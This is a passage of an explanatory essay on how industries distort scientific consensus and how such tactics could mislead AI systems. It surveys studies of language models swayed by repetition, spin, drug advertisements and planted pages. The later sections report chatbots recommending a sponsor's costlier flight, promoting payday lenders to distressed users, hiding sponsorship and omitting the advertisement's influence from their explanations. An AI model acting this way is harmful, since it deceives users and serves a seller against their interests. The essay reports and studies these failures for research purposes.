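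Drug companies funded the second kind of study, which used the quicker measure. Researchers who used it published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard even among cardiologists without industry money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

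Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. But the companies went beyond selection by arranging for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should judge such drugs, and speakers there argued that measuring deaths was too expensive.

To show that selection could work by itself, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists whose beliefs money could not change. In the simulation, patients do well 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it, but each scientist's method skews the results somewhat up or down. The company funds anyone whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin. Funding lets those scientists run more trials, so their colleagues see more of their results. Scientists also leave from time to time, and newcomers copy the methods of those who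 remain in proportion to their output. If funding raises a scientist's output from 75 trials a round to 175, newcomers become more than twice as likely to copy her method.

Even modest funding made the community much less likely to reach the truth. The effect depended on scientists using different methods, because otherwise the company would gain nothing by choosing among them. This complicates Miller's advice to look for diversity, since varied methods make agreement more informative when nobody is interfering but also give a sponsor more to select from.

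When a simulated public agency gave grants to the most productive scientists, it favoured those whom industry had already made productive, and the scientific community did worse. The community did better if the agency judged productivity without counting industry-funded trials. A real agency would struggle to apply that rule if researchers did not disclose their funding, and many social media researchers did not.

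An industry can also mislead readers with true findings by funding research on subjects that draw attention away from its own products. Weatherall and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's support for Wilhelm Hueper, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies, which can shift attention from the design of their platforms by supporting sincere work on how users should spot and label misinformation.

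Research on another cause can lower even a rational reader's suspicion of a product. Suppose a disease has become more common, and either a product or something else, or both, must be responsible. If each explanation seemed 50% likely beforehand, the rise in disease raises the probability of each to 67%. Proof that the other cause is real then lowers the product's probability back to 50%. The reader is right to make that adjustment, but will end up trusting the product too much if the sponsor pays for research on every cause except its own product.

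### Testing the assumptions

All these models are very simple, and some philosophers say that such idealised models show at most how something could happen. Weatherall and colleagues claim somewhat more, because historians have documented companies using these strategies. But they accept that simulations alone cannot prove that selective sharing delayed action on smoking.

The policymakers in these models are described as rational, but they are rational only in the narrow sense that they apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result. They never consider why the propagandist sent it. A reader who did could recover much of the truth, as the table shows, so the models' relevance depends partly on whether real people consider the propagandist's motives.

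Many people do not correct for evidence they aren't shown. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) had participants estimate something from a set of signals, some of which did not appear on their screens. Some participants corrected fully for the missing signals, but many answered exactly as if those signals did not exist. The tasks were abstract, and people may be more suspicious of a company with something to sell. But the participants had the information they needed to correct for the missing signals, which readers of science usually lack.

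Readers who do allow for selection may still learn too little. *Verifiable Communication on Networks* (Gieczewski, 2021) models people who cannot lie but can pretend to have no information. In this model, the truth fails to reach everyone unless many people know the facts at the outset. Silence is hard to interpret because an honest person with nothing to report looks like someone hiding bad news.

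In Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection, the company knows from the start how far each scientist's method favours its drug, which no real company could know. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that the result depended on this assumption. In their version, the company starts without this knowledge, funds scientists by trial and error, and learns which ones produce the results it wants. To their surprise, the company still disrupted the consensus, and it could push scientists towards the wrong conclusion when their methods varied enough.

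The modelers also tried a funder that chose scientists at random, which partly counteracted the company's influence. They suggest that real agencies consider lotteries among proposals that have passed a quality check. The result depends on the assumption that methods are right on average, so that a random sample of scientists leans towards the truth. A lottery would help less in a field where most scientists already shared a flawed method, as cardiologists did by the mid-1980s.

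In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) replaced the coin-toss experiments with real temperature records from 1950 to 2017. Their simulated scientists typically judged the trend over 15 or 30 years. A minority of contrarians typically looked at three years at a time, the climate equivalent of a small study, and read the trends with a bias against warming. The scientists still became convinced that the climate was changing, but it took them longer than it did without the contrarians. A simulated public that heard from both groups stayed undecided. This roughly matches what happened to opinion in the United States, but the match is only moderate support for the model because other causes could produce the same pattern. Zollman (2025) similarly notes that in laboratory tests of network models, a group's overall behaviour may fit the prediction even though its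 members reason quite differently from the simulated ones.

Scientists already have a partial defence in meta-analysis, which pools all the studies on a question. Romero's *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-correct?* used simulations to argue that whether pooling leads to the right answer depends on how the scientific community works. In *Self-correction in science*, Bruner and Holman (2019) were more hopeful, provided that scientists want the truth and keep developing better statistical tools to account for unpublished results.

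Pooling studies should defeat selective sharing, because anyone who searches the literature properly can find the studies the propagandist left out. It works less well against biased production, where the missing studies are in a company's files and analysts have to find them in trial registers or infer them from gaps in the published results. It may not work at all against industrial selection. Every study is available, but if most of them used the sponsor's preferred method, the pooled result will share that method's bias.

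## How the same tactics could steer an AI that defers to consensus

A chatbot answering a question about a painkiller or a weedkiller is in much the same position as the policymakers in the propaganda models. It depends on other people's accounts of the research and runs no experiments itself. If its developers have told it to defer to expert consensus, its answer will depend on how it works out what the experts think.

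Nobody keeps a register of expert opinion, so a language model has to infer what experts think from how often a claim appears in its training text, the documents a search returns, the conclusions of review articles, or the statements of official bodies such as health agencies and medical societies. Real systems mix all four, but companies have had a different way of distorting each one.

### Four readings of consensus

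A model learns by predicting text, so it tends to reproduce a claim that many documents repeat, unless later training corrects it. About 440 articles used the 1980 letter on hospital patients as evidence that addiction was rare. A model trained on all of them would have learned from about 440 repetitions of a claim that rested on a single search of hospital records. Developers usually remove exact copies from training text, but this would not remove articles that make the same point in different words. Distraction research can also skew what a model learns without including any false statements. If most articles on lung cancer concern hormones and air pollution, a model will associate the disease with those causes more strongly than it should.

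Retrieval draws on far fewer documents than training does, often only a handful, so a company can influence an answer by having the right document ready. In 1959, Hill and Knowlton had Clarence Cook Little's reply to the Surgeon General ready. A search that returned one page from each man would have reproduced the newspapers' false balance.

Review articles should be harder to distort by repetition, because a competent reviewer counts each study once. Industry can still distort a review by sponsoring it, choosing its author or ghostwriting it. An AI that trusts reviews over single studies is exposed to all three tactics, as readers of reviews on sugar and glyphosate were.

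Official bodies are few and slow to issue statements, and newspaper coverage doesn't give anyone extra votes on their committees. To influence them, a company has to supply the data, as the lead industry did, or pay the people who write the guidelines, as opioid makers did. A company can also delay an unwelcome statement, as the tobacco industry did with the report on second-hand smoke, and leave an AI with nothing official to cite.

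### A test on past questions

Suppose a developer trained a model on everything published up to a certain year, then asked it a question whose answer a company wanted to influence. The table reconstructs the likely answers from the case histories. Nobody has run the experiment, and the entries for training text and retrieval are the least certain. The last column adds a rule of always presenting both sides, regardless of the balance of opinion.

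| Question | Training text | Retrieved documents | Review articles | Official bodies | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? (1960) | Disputed: wrong | Disputed: wrong | Yes: right | Yes: right | Disputed: wrong |
| Does smoking cause lung cancer? (1965) | Probably yes: right | Yes, beside industry denials: mostly right | Yes: right | Yes: right | Disputed: wrong |
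| Does lead from gasoline harm the public? (1960) | No: wrong | No: wrong | No: wrong | No sign of it: wrong | Mostly no, with few critics to quote: wrong |
| Does sugar contribute to heart disease? (1970) | Fat matters more: reasonable | Depends on the wording of the question | Only fat matters: too certain | Eat less saturated fat: no clear answer on sugar | Disputed: right at the time |
| Do patients who take opioids for long-term pain often become addicted? (2000) | Rarely: wrong | Rarely: wrong | Rarely: wrong | Rarely: wrong | Disputed: closer to the truth |

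Some of these entries are debatable. In 1960 the official answer on smoking came from the Surgeon General's article and the 1957 study group, because the formal reports of 1962 and 1964 had not yet appeared. If Judge Kessler dated the consensus correctly, "disputed" was a fair description of expert opinion in 1960, though a poor guide to the danger of cigarettes. On sugar, a careful reader in 1970 would have called the question open and considered the case against fat stronger than the case against sugar.

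Deferring to official bodies gave the right answer on tobacco in both years because the officials examined the evidence themselves. It failed on lead and opioids because the distortion had reached the officials' own evidence and advisers. A committee can't consult studies that nobody has done, though it can reject a weak objection to a large body of good ones.

An AI that presents both sides has the opposite weakness, because a few dissenters are enough to make a question look open, and anyone who can pay for dissent can keep it looking open indefinitely. However, presenting both sides would have led an AI in 2000 to report older doctors' fear of addiction when the professional societies were playing it down. It would have helped less with lead, because the industry's research monopoly had left few critics to quote.

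These questions all come from cases where an industry interfered, so the table exaggerates how often official bodies are wrong. For a rough calculation with invented figures, suppose an independent panel is right 95% of the time and an industry-captured panel is right 20% of the time. A right answer scores one point, a wrong answer zero, and "disputed" half a point. On average, deferring to the panel then scores higher than presenting both sides, as long as industries have captured fewer than 60% of panels.

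The result depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses four points, a right one gains one and "disputed" scores zero, the break-even point falls to 20%. A confident mistake about a drug that millions of people take could easily do that much harm. An AI that could tell captured panels from independent ones, even imperfectly, could do better than either rule.

### Which sources models prefer

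The ranking of sources that a model learns in training also affects what it treats as the consensus. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured this ranking in 13 language models that anyone can download. The test used invented people, buildings and events so that no model could already know the answers. Each model was given two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. One table might carry the name of a made-up government agency and the other that of a made-up social media user. The researchers measured how far the names shifted the probability the model gave to each answer.

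All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. The overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking would have worked well for a question about smoking in 1965 but badly for one about lead in 1960. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that the ranking is right, and they point out that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions.

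Repetition overturned the ranking. The researchers compared one government agency's answer with a rival answer that social media users all gave, which they presented in three ways.

| How the rival answer appeared | Average shift towards it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 34 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30 |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6 |

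Repeating the first user's table moved the models by 30 points, while adding a second user who agreed, without repeating the table, moved them by only 6. This is almost the reverse of what the evidence justifies, since a second user's agreement is some evidence and a duplicate table adds none. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred the social media answer to the government's, even if both copies came from one user.

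The researchers then told the models to consider each source's credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. In one small model, extra training combined with an instruction about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

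The experiment was much simpler than a real conversation. The models had to choose between labelled answers without reasoning step by step, and most were much smaller than today's leading systems. A model that could compare the tables step by step might well detect that two were identical. It might have more trouble detecting that 440 differently worded articles share a source, but the experiment did not test this.

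Asking a model which source is more credible is an unreliable way to predict which one it will choose when sources conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared models' answers to the direct question with their choices between conflicting sources. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction, and in 38 the preference significantly reversed.

### Private clinics in chatbots' links

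When a chatbot retrieves web pages to answer a question, its evidence can include a seller's own pages. Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and his colleagues asked six chatbots common questions about stem cell treatments for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, such as "Are stem cells good for autism?". They ran 540 queries from five cities in Europe and North America, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). Scientists are still researching stem cell treatments for these conditions, but many private clinics already sell unproven ones.

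The answers contained 5,025 links, or about nine each. Research institutions were the largest group of sources, at 49.1%. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4%, about six times the share from governments and other public institutions (3.7%). Snyder said the chatbots present information as "a sort of ground truth with a little link" to a source that looks reputable.

The share of for-profit providers varied enormously between chatbots:

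| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six were drawing on much the same internet, so the differences probably come from how each company's system searches for and selects pages. A developer could presumably reduce the number of sellers among the sources. Counting links does not show what the answers said, though, and a chatbot could cite a clinic while warning the user about it. Whether stem cells help a particular condition is also the type of question that clinics have most reason to write pages about.

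Among the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy the researchers had not asked about. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages on stem cells purely to appear in related searches. If so, the clinics were trying to influence search engines, and the chatbots picked up their pages as a result.

Companies, governments and campaigners could also write material mainly for AI systems to find or learn from. They would want to produce a lot of it and make it look like a reliable source, much as the tobacco industry's periodical resembled a medical journal. People who received that periodical could at least see who had sent it, whereas someone reading a chatbot's summary may never see the pages it is based on.

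### AI-written papers

AI has also made it easy to produce documents that look like research. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, an early study of such papers, searched for two stock phrases that ChatGPT once produced, including "as of my last knowledge update". It found 139 papers with suspected undeclared use of AI, which Google Scholar listed alongside ordinary research. Of these, 19 were in indexed journals, which have passed some check on quality, and 89 were in non-indexed journals. Health, the environment and computing accounted for 57% of the 139 papers. The search missed any paper from which the phrases had been deleted, so it could not measure how common the practice was, and AI models have improved greatly since.

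A newer case involves the organised production of papers with fabricated details. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that language models asked to invent an expert keep choosing the same few names, including "Elena Vasquez". They then examined papers on Zenodo, a public research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, that were labelled as coming from two journals, neither of which had a record in the main registry of scholarly publications. They found 1,655 papers with fabricated details. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77.

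Whoever uploaded the papers gave them publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but 99% were registered in March and April 2026, according to the archive's records, which users cannot change. Backdating could make a new claim appear to have an established literature behind it. The papers also had genuine DOIs, the permanent identifiers that databases use to collect scholarly work. But as of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of them, and they had not begun to appear in lists of citations to real work.

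Brzozowski and Chung do not link the papers to any company that wanted to promote a product, and the uploader may only have wanted to inflate publication counts. To influence an AI, such papers would be more useful for manufacturing doubt than for manufacturing consensus. They add volume, which can distort a count of claims or a careless search. Monsanto wanted well-known toxicologists on its review because readers already trusted them, and an invented author has no such reputation. Fabricated studies could still affect a trusted review if its authors did not check each study's source.

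Influential papers can reach AI systems without anyone deliberately seeding them. Kaurov and Oreskes warned in Undark that anyone who looks into glyphosate by using a search engine or talking to an AI depends heavily on Wikipedia and the academic literature, both of which contained the Monsanto-assisted review.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules address manufactured doubt more directly than manufactured consensus. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructed the assistant to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where no valid opposing view existed, the assistant was to answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". A model that followed these rules in 1965 would not have treated the harm of smoking as an open question.

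OpenAI's rule of giving views attention in proportion to both acceptance and evidence is less helpful against manufactured consensus, because a view can be more widely accepted than the evidence warrants, as happened with lead in 1960. The rule did not specify which should count for more. OpenAI also listed selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints among the ways an assistant might steer a user towards its own agenda, but an assistant with no agenda can still repeat the emphasis and omissions that a company introduced years earlier.

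OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes following relevant professional norms. That probably refers to conduct more than to facts, but in 2000 the professional norm was to treat pain more aggressively with opioids.

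In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 rules are therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's general approach, though individual passages may have changed.

Anthropic gives its model more explicit permission to depart from expert opinion. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, it asks the model to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", a line quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree*. It also wants Claude to be calibrated, with confidence that matches the strength of its evidence. A calibrated model in 2000 would have reported both that the medical societies thought addiction was rare and that they had little long-term evidence.

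This permission has its own risk, because manufactured doubt consists largely of arguments that look like good reasons. A model that accepted R. A. Fisher's genetic argument in 1965 could have concluded that it was following the constitution. Avoiding the mistake would have required knowing that Jerome Cornfield's group had answered the argument in 1959.

Anthropic demands unusual honesty from Claude because people will need to trust what influential AIs tell them, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. An AI's influence also makes its errors more harmful. When a million people consult the same model, their agreement is no more informative than that of judges who all copied one source. If they publish what they learned, later models may treat it as a million separate opinions.

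### Whether reading more would solve the problem

An AI can read far more than any doctor or official, which is the best reply to these worries. At a minute per document, a person working full time would need about 117 years to read the 14 million tobacco documents at UCSF, and another 250 to read the 30 million that Purdue and the Sacklers must release. An AI could search both collections, trace a claim through its citations, and check whether apparently separate reviews share authors, funders or data.

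Checking the original papers would have helped most with opioids, because those papers were publicly available. A model that looked them up in 2000 could have seen how weak they were without any company documents. It could also have caught the double standard in the 1967 sugar review.

Company documents usually become public long after a review is published. Monsanto's came out 17 years later, and the sugar industry's about 50 years later. An AI judging a new product will seldom have such documents to read, so the absence of incriminating ones is very weak evidence that the company behaved well.

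A model may also give too little weight to a document it has access to. Many authors kept citing the glyphosate review without mentioning the Monsanto emails. A model that rated the review by its citation count would still have rated it as reliable, even with the emails in its training text. To discount the review, the model would have had to connect a few emails with a paper that hundreds of authors treated as ordinary science.

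Lead is the hardest case for this reply. A model with the whole published record of 1960 could have found Alice Hamilton's and Yandell Henderson's warnings from 1925 and traced much of the evidence to one laboratory in Cincinnati. Those findings would have justified much less confidence that leaded gasoline was safe. But the model could not have established how much harm the lead was doing, because Patterson had not yet published his measurements and Needleman had not yet collected the children's teeth.

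## Whether language models discount sources with a stake

A language model that traced the 1960 evidence on lead to one laboratory in Cincinnati would still have to decide how much to discount that evidence for its lead industry funding. Several research teams have tested whether models make such adjustments. Most of their experiments involve salespeople, advertisers or colleagues, so they are only indirect evidence about how models treat company-funded science.

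Larger language models discount sources with a stake much as people do when a short text makes the motive obvious. In longer, more realistic material they often fail to, even when they can describe the problem accurately if asked about it directly.

### Advice from people with something to gain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, first tested models with a guessing game. A player guesses how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains, sees a number from a partner, and may then revise the guess. The number is either the partner's advice or the partner's own answer, which the player sees secretly and the partner therefore had no reason to falsify. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, revised their guesses more towards the secretly seen answers than towards the advice. They also moved further towards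 the partner's number when the rules rewarded cooperation than when the players were competing. Reasoning step by step made both models follow the partner more in every condition.

The researchers then gave ten models recommendations about finance, property and medicine. The recommenders differed in how close they were to the listener, from a stranger to a loved one, and in how much they would earn if the listener took the advice. The researchers compared each model's ratings of the recommended options with people's ratings and with those of a "rational model", a formula for how far a sensible listener should trust advice.

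In the formula, a recommender cares partly about the listener and partly about herself. If λ is the weight she puts on the listener's interests, between 0 and 1, her gain is λ times the listener's outcome plus (1 − λ) times her own. Suppose a bad investment would cost the listener 10 and earn the recommender a commission of 20. If λ is 0.5, she gains 5 by recommending it, so her recommendation is weak evidence that the investment is good. If λ is 0.9, she loses 7 and has reason to keep quiet, so her recommendation is much stronger evidence.

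Ratings from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B correlated closely with people's ratings (0.92 to 0.94) and with the formula (0.79 to 0.91), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Three smaller models scored between 0.29 and 0.61 against the formula. Models that reason at length before answering were also less consistent. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the advice itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice, which is usually a chatbot's role.

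For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos promoting products such as nutrition supplements. They removed the product names so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated each product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the formula averaged about 0.06 and never exceeded 0.19.

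Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the average to about 0.18 and the best result to 0.31. The match was generally better for the shortest quarter of transcripts than for the longest, which suggests that other details distract models from the motive.

Part of the drop may come from the test itself. In the simple scenarios the payment ranged from nothing to a large sum, but every YouTube presenter had a sponsor, so the motive hardly varied. A reader who sensibly discounted every advertisement by the same amount would also show a weak correlation. The low correlations show that the models' quality ratings did not follow their own ratings of trust and incentives, but not that the models believed the advertisements.

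### A plausible method against a hint of a motive

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) compared how much language models are influenced by a source's conflict of interest and by a technical-sounding method. The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources gave conflicting figures, and had to give one estimate.

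In one thread, an investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a company keeps. An analyst says 75%, while a senior partner, a bank and one of the company's customers give figures that average 46%. Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst as how far the model's answer moved from the others' average towards the analyst's figure, as a fraction of the distance between the two. An answer of 46% scores 0 and 75% scores 1. Two other threads are about the returns on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

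When the analyst gave only a bare figure and nobody agreed with it, the models mostly ignored it. Adding a plausible description of the data and method, with valid statistics, raised reliance on the analyst by 0.445, or about 13 percentage points in the customer example. Hints of a conflict of interest also raised reliance, but only by 0.056 in the same situation and by 0.018 on average over all versions of the threads.

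These results are weak evidence of how language models would treat a funding statement in a journal, because each hint was a single remark whose importance the language model had to work out. The investment analyst, for example, mentions building the forecasting model when "I sourced them", meaning that the analyst had brought the company to the firm as a possible deal. Some remarks did not reveal a conflict of interest. The epidemiologist in the disease thread mentions presenting the disease model at a conference or, in another version, that it had predicted an earlier outbreak, which is a reason for more trust. Other remarks concerned the analyst's rivals, and a language model that trusted those rivals less would move towards the analyst's view. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to interpret.

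The experiment gives clearer evidence about how statistics affect the analyst's influence. In some versions, the analyst reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. This is impossible, because a sample of that size gives an interval of roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, more than 50 times as wide. Across the three threads, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

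All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they saw the analyst's message alone and had to review its statistics. In the full thread, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. The other two impossible statistics were subtler, and models questioned them in under 7% of cases.

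When the analyst described a method unsuited to the question, the models gave the figure hardly more weight than a bare assertion. But they failed to check whether the numbers were consistent with a suitable method.

This is worrying for company-funded research because a model that judges a source mainly by its description of a method would have little reason to discount sponsored drug trials. Lundh's team found that these trials use methods about as good as those of other trials.

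Pradhan and Goley also tried three additions to the models' instructions. Telling them to think critically had almost no effect. Telling them to check the statistics, or giving them a checklist of the exact checks needed, made several models rely less on the impossible figures, but also less on valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism. That seems slightly too harsh, because the checklist reduced GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics by 0.22 and on valid ones by only 0.04, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.39 and 0.18. The checklist was unrealistically helpful, though, since it named the kinds of error the researchers had planted.

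### Spin in medical abstracts

Doctors often read only a paper's abstract, where authors have the most freedom to make a disappointing trial sound successful. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials, none of which had found a significant benefit on its main outcome. Each abstract came in two versions, one with spin and one that earlier researchers had rewritten without it. The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients.

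Human experts in the earlier study had rated the treatment 0.71 points higher when they read the version with spin. The models rated it 3.38 points higher on average, and all 22 were more susceptible than the experts. Yet many models could recognise spin. When asked whether the abstracts contained it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly, although the average model managed only 67%.

Yun's team later added 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research and had GPT-4o write the versions without spin. The table shows how much spin raised the average rating under different prompts.

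| What the prompt contained | Cancer abstracts | Other specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question about benefit | 3.38 points | 1.99 points |
| A correct label saying whether the abstract had spin | 1.94 points | 1.05 points |
| The model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 points | 2.00 points |
| An instruction to look for spin first and then rate the benefit | 1.14 points | A smaller improvement |

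Asking the models to look for spin before anything else removed about two-thirds of its effect in the cancer abstracts, but the models were still more easily swayed than the experts had been without help. On the newer abstracts, a model's own verdict on spin did not help in judging benefit, probably in part because the models detected spin less accurately there.

Some of the gap between the two versions reflects missing information as much as gullibility. In one example, about a test for precancerous changes, the abstract with spin gave results only for women with mildly abnormal smears, for whom the new method seemed better. Its readers could not have known that the results for all the women, which the neutral version gave, showed no significant difference. But the human experts lacked the same information and were much less impressed.

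Spin can also reach people who never see the abstract. All 22 models wrote plain-language summaries, and three models rated the treatments from these summaries. The three models gave higher scores when the original abstract contained spin, by 2.47 to 4.32 points on the cancer trials, depending on which model did the rating.

Nobody told the models who had paid for the trials, so this experiment tests their response to favourable wording, not to sponsorship. Lundh's team found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored drug studies, so a model easily swayed by wording would tend to favour sponsors even without being told who they were.

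### Reaching the same conclusion as a systematic review

A careful reader of a set of trials also has to decide which are too weak to rely on. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, they gave 24 models the studies behind the reviewers' conclusion and asked whether the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

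The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Models did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every individual study supported the reviewers' answer, compared with 41% when none did. Asking the models to consider each study's design, population and grade of evidence did not remove the pattern.

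Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings. The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Small trials can each be inconclusive and still show a clear effect when a reviewer pools them, so a model can also fail by combining the numbers badly. The measure of agreement was partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged whether each study supported the reviewers' answer. If it misread a study when judging it alone, it would probably misread that study again when given the others. The models also had only an abstract for about two-thirds of the 329 articles, while the Cochrane reviewers could consult more than the abstracts.

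### A drug advertisement before the question

In November 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published an experiment by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by doctors, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of answers with the advertisement and 35% without it. The team analysed 258,559 answers in all.

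The effect differed greatly between developers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French article on the study.

| Developer | Rise in choices of the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Google (three Gemini models) | More than 20 percentage points |
| OpenAI | 3 to 18 percentage points |
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) | No clear effect |

In four combinations of model and case, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. Two of the four involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

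The advertisement mostly changed which of several suitable drugs the models recommended. It did not clearly lead them to recommend unproven supplements or poor treatments. That limits the danger to an individual patient but also makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor checking the answer against a guideline would find nothing wrong with it. Many expensive drugs compete with cheaper ones that work about as well, so such a shift could be worth a great deal to a manufacturer.

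The models' answers gave readers little warning of the advertisement's influence. When models explained their choice in their own words, only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the advertisement. The share ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Explanations for choosing the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in the other explanations. The models' stated confidence did not change.

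The setting was artificial, since each conversation consisted of a single question with one advertisement in it. A model that had overlooked a suitable drug might also reasonably consider it after seeing it advertised. That can't justify the whole effect, because the claims came from the seller and the patient's condition had not changed. The researchers did not study whether such answers change what doctors prescribe.

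Marketing may also affect a model through its training text. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models overwhelmingly favoured particular drug products, even over others with the same active ingredient. Their choices were associated with a brand's reputation and online visibility, and often differed from what doctors prescribe. A brand can be well known for reasons other than advertising, so this is weaker evidence of marketing's effect than an experiment that adds an advertisement and measures what changes.

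### When the operator has the conflict of interest

A chatbot's operator, the company that deploys it and writes its standing instructions, may also want to sell something. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site sponsored by certain airlines. The site offered a user two flights to Mumbai on similar schedules, one from a sponsor at $1,200 to $1,500 and one from another airline at $500 to $700. The instructions mentioned the sponsorship deal but did not order the models to recommend the sponsor.

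Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsor's flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsor's flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When a user asked to book the other airline, these ten still brought up the sponsor's flight in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those they did not clearly say it was sponsored.

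In another test, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search, which could have counted a warning about payday loans as a promotion. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies by hand and estimated that this happened less than 2% of the time, but 30 replies are too few to rule out a rate several times higher.

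Small technical choices can greatly change such results. In a first attempt at the flight experiment, Maier's team set too short a limit on replies from the model that judged the answers. Many verdicts came back blank, and the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%, while the original paper implied about 65%. Readers therefore cannot safely compare rates from different studies unless the researchers used the same code.

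These experiments test something different from the ones on paid recommenders and medical abstracts. A booking assistant that recommends the sponsor's flight is following its operator's wishes, and may have correctly identified the airline's motive. It is more like a doctor on an opioid maker's speaker programme than a doctor in the audience. Making a model better at spotting motives would not necessarily change its behaviour here.

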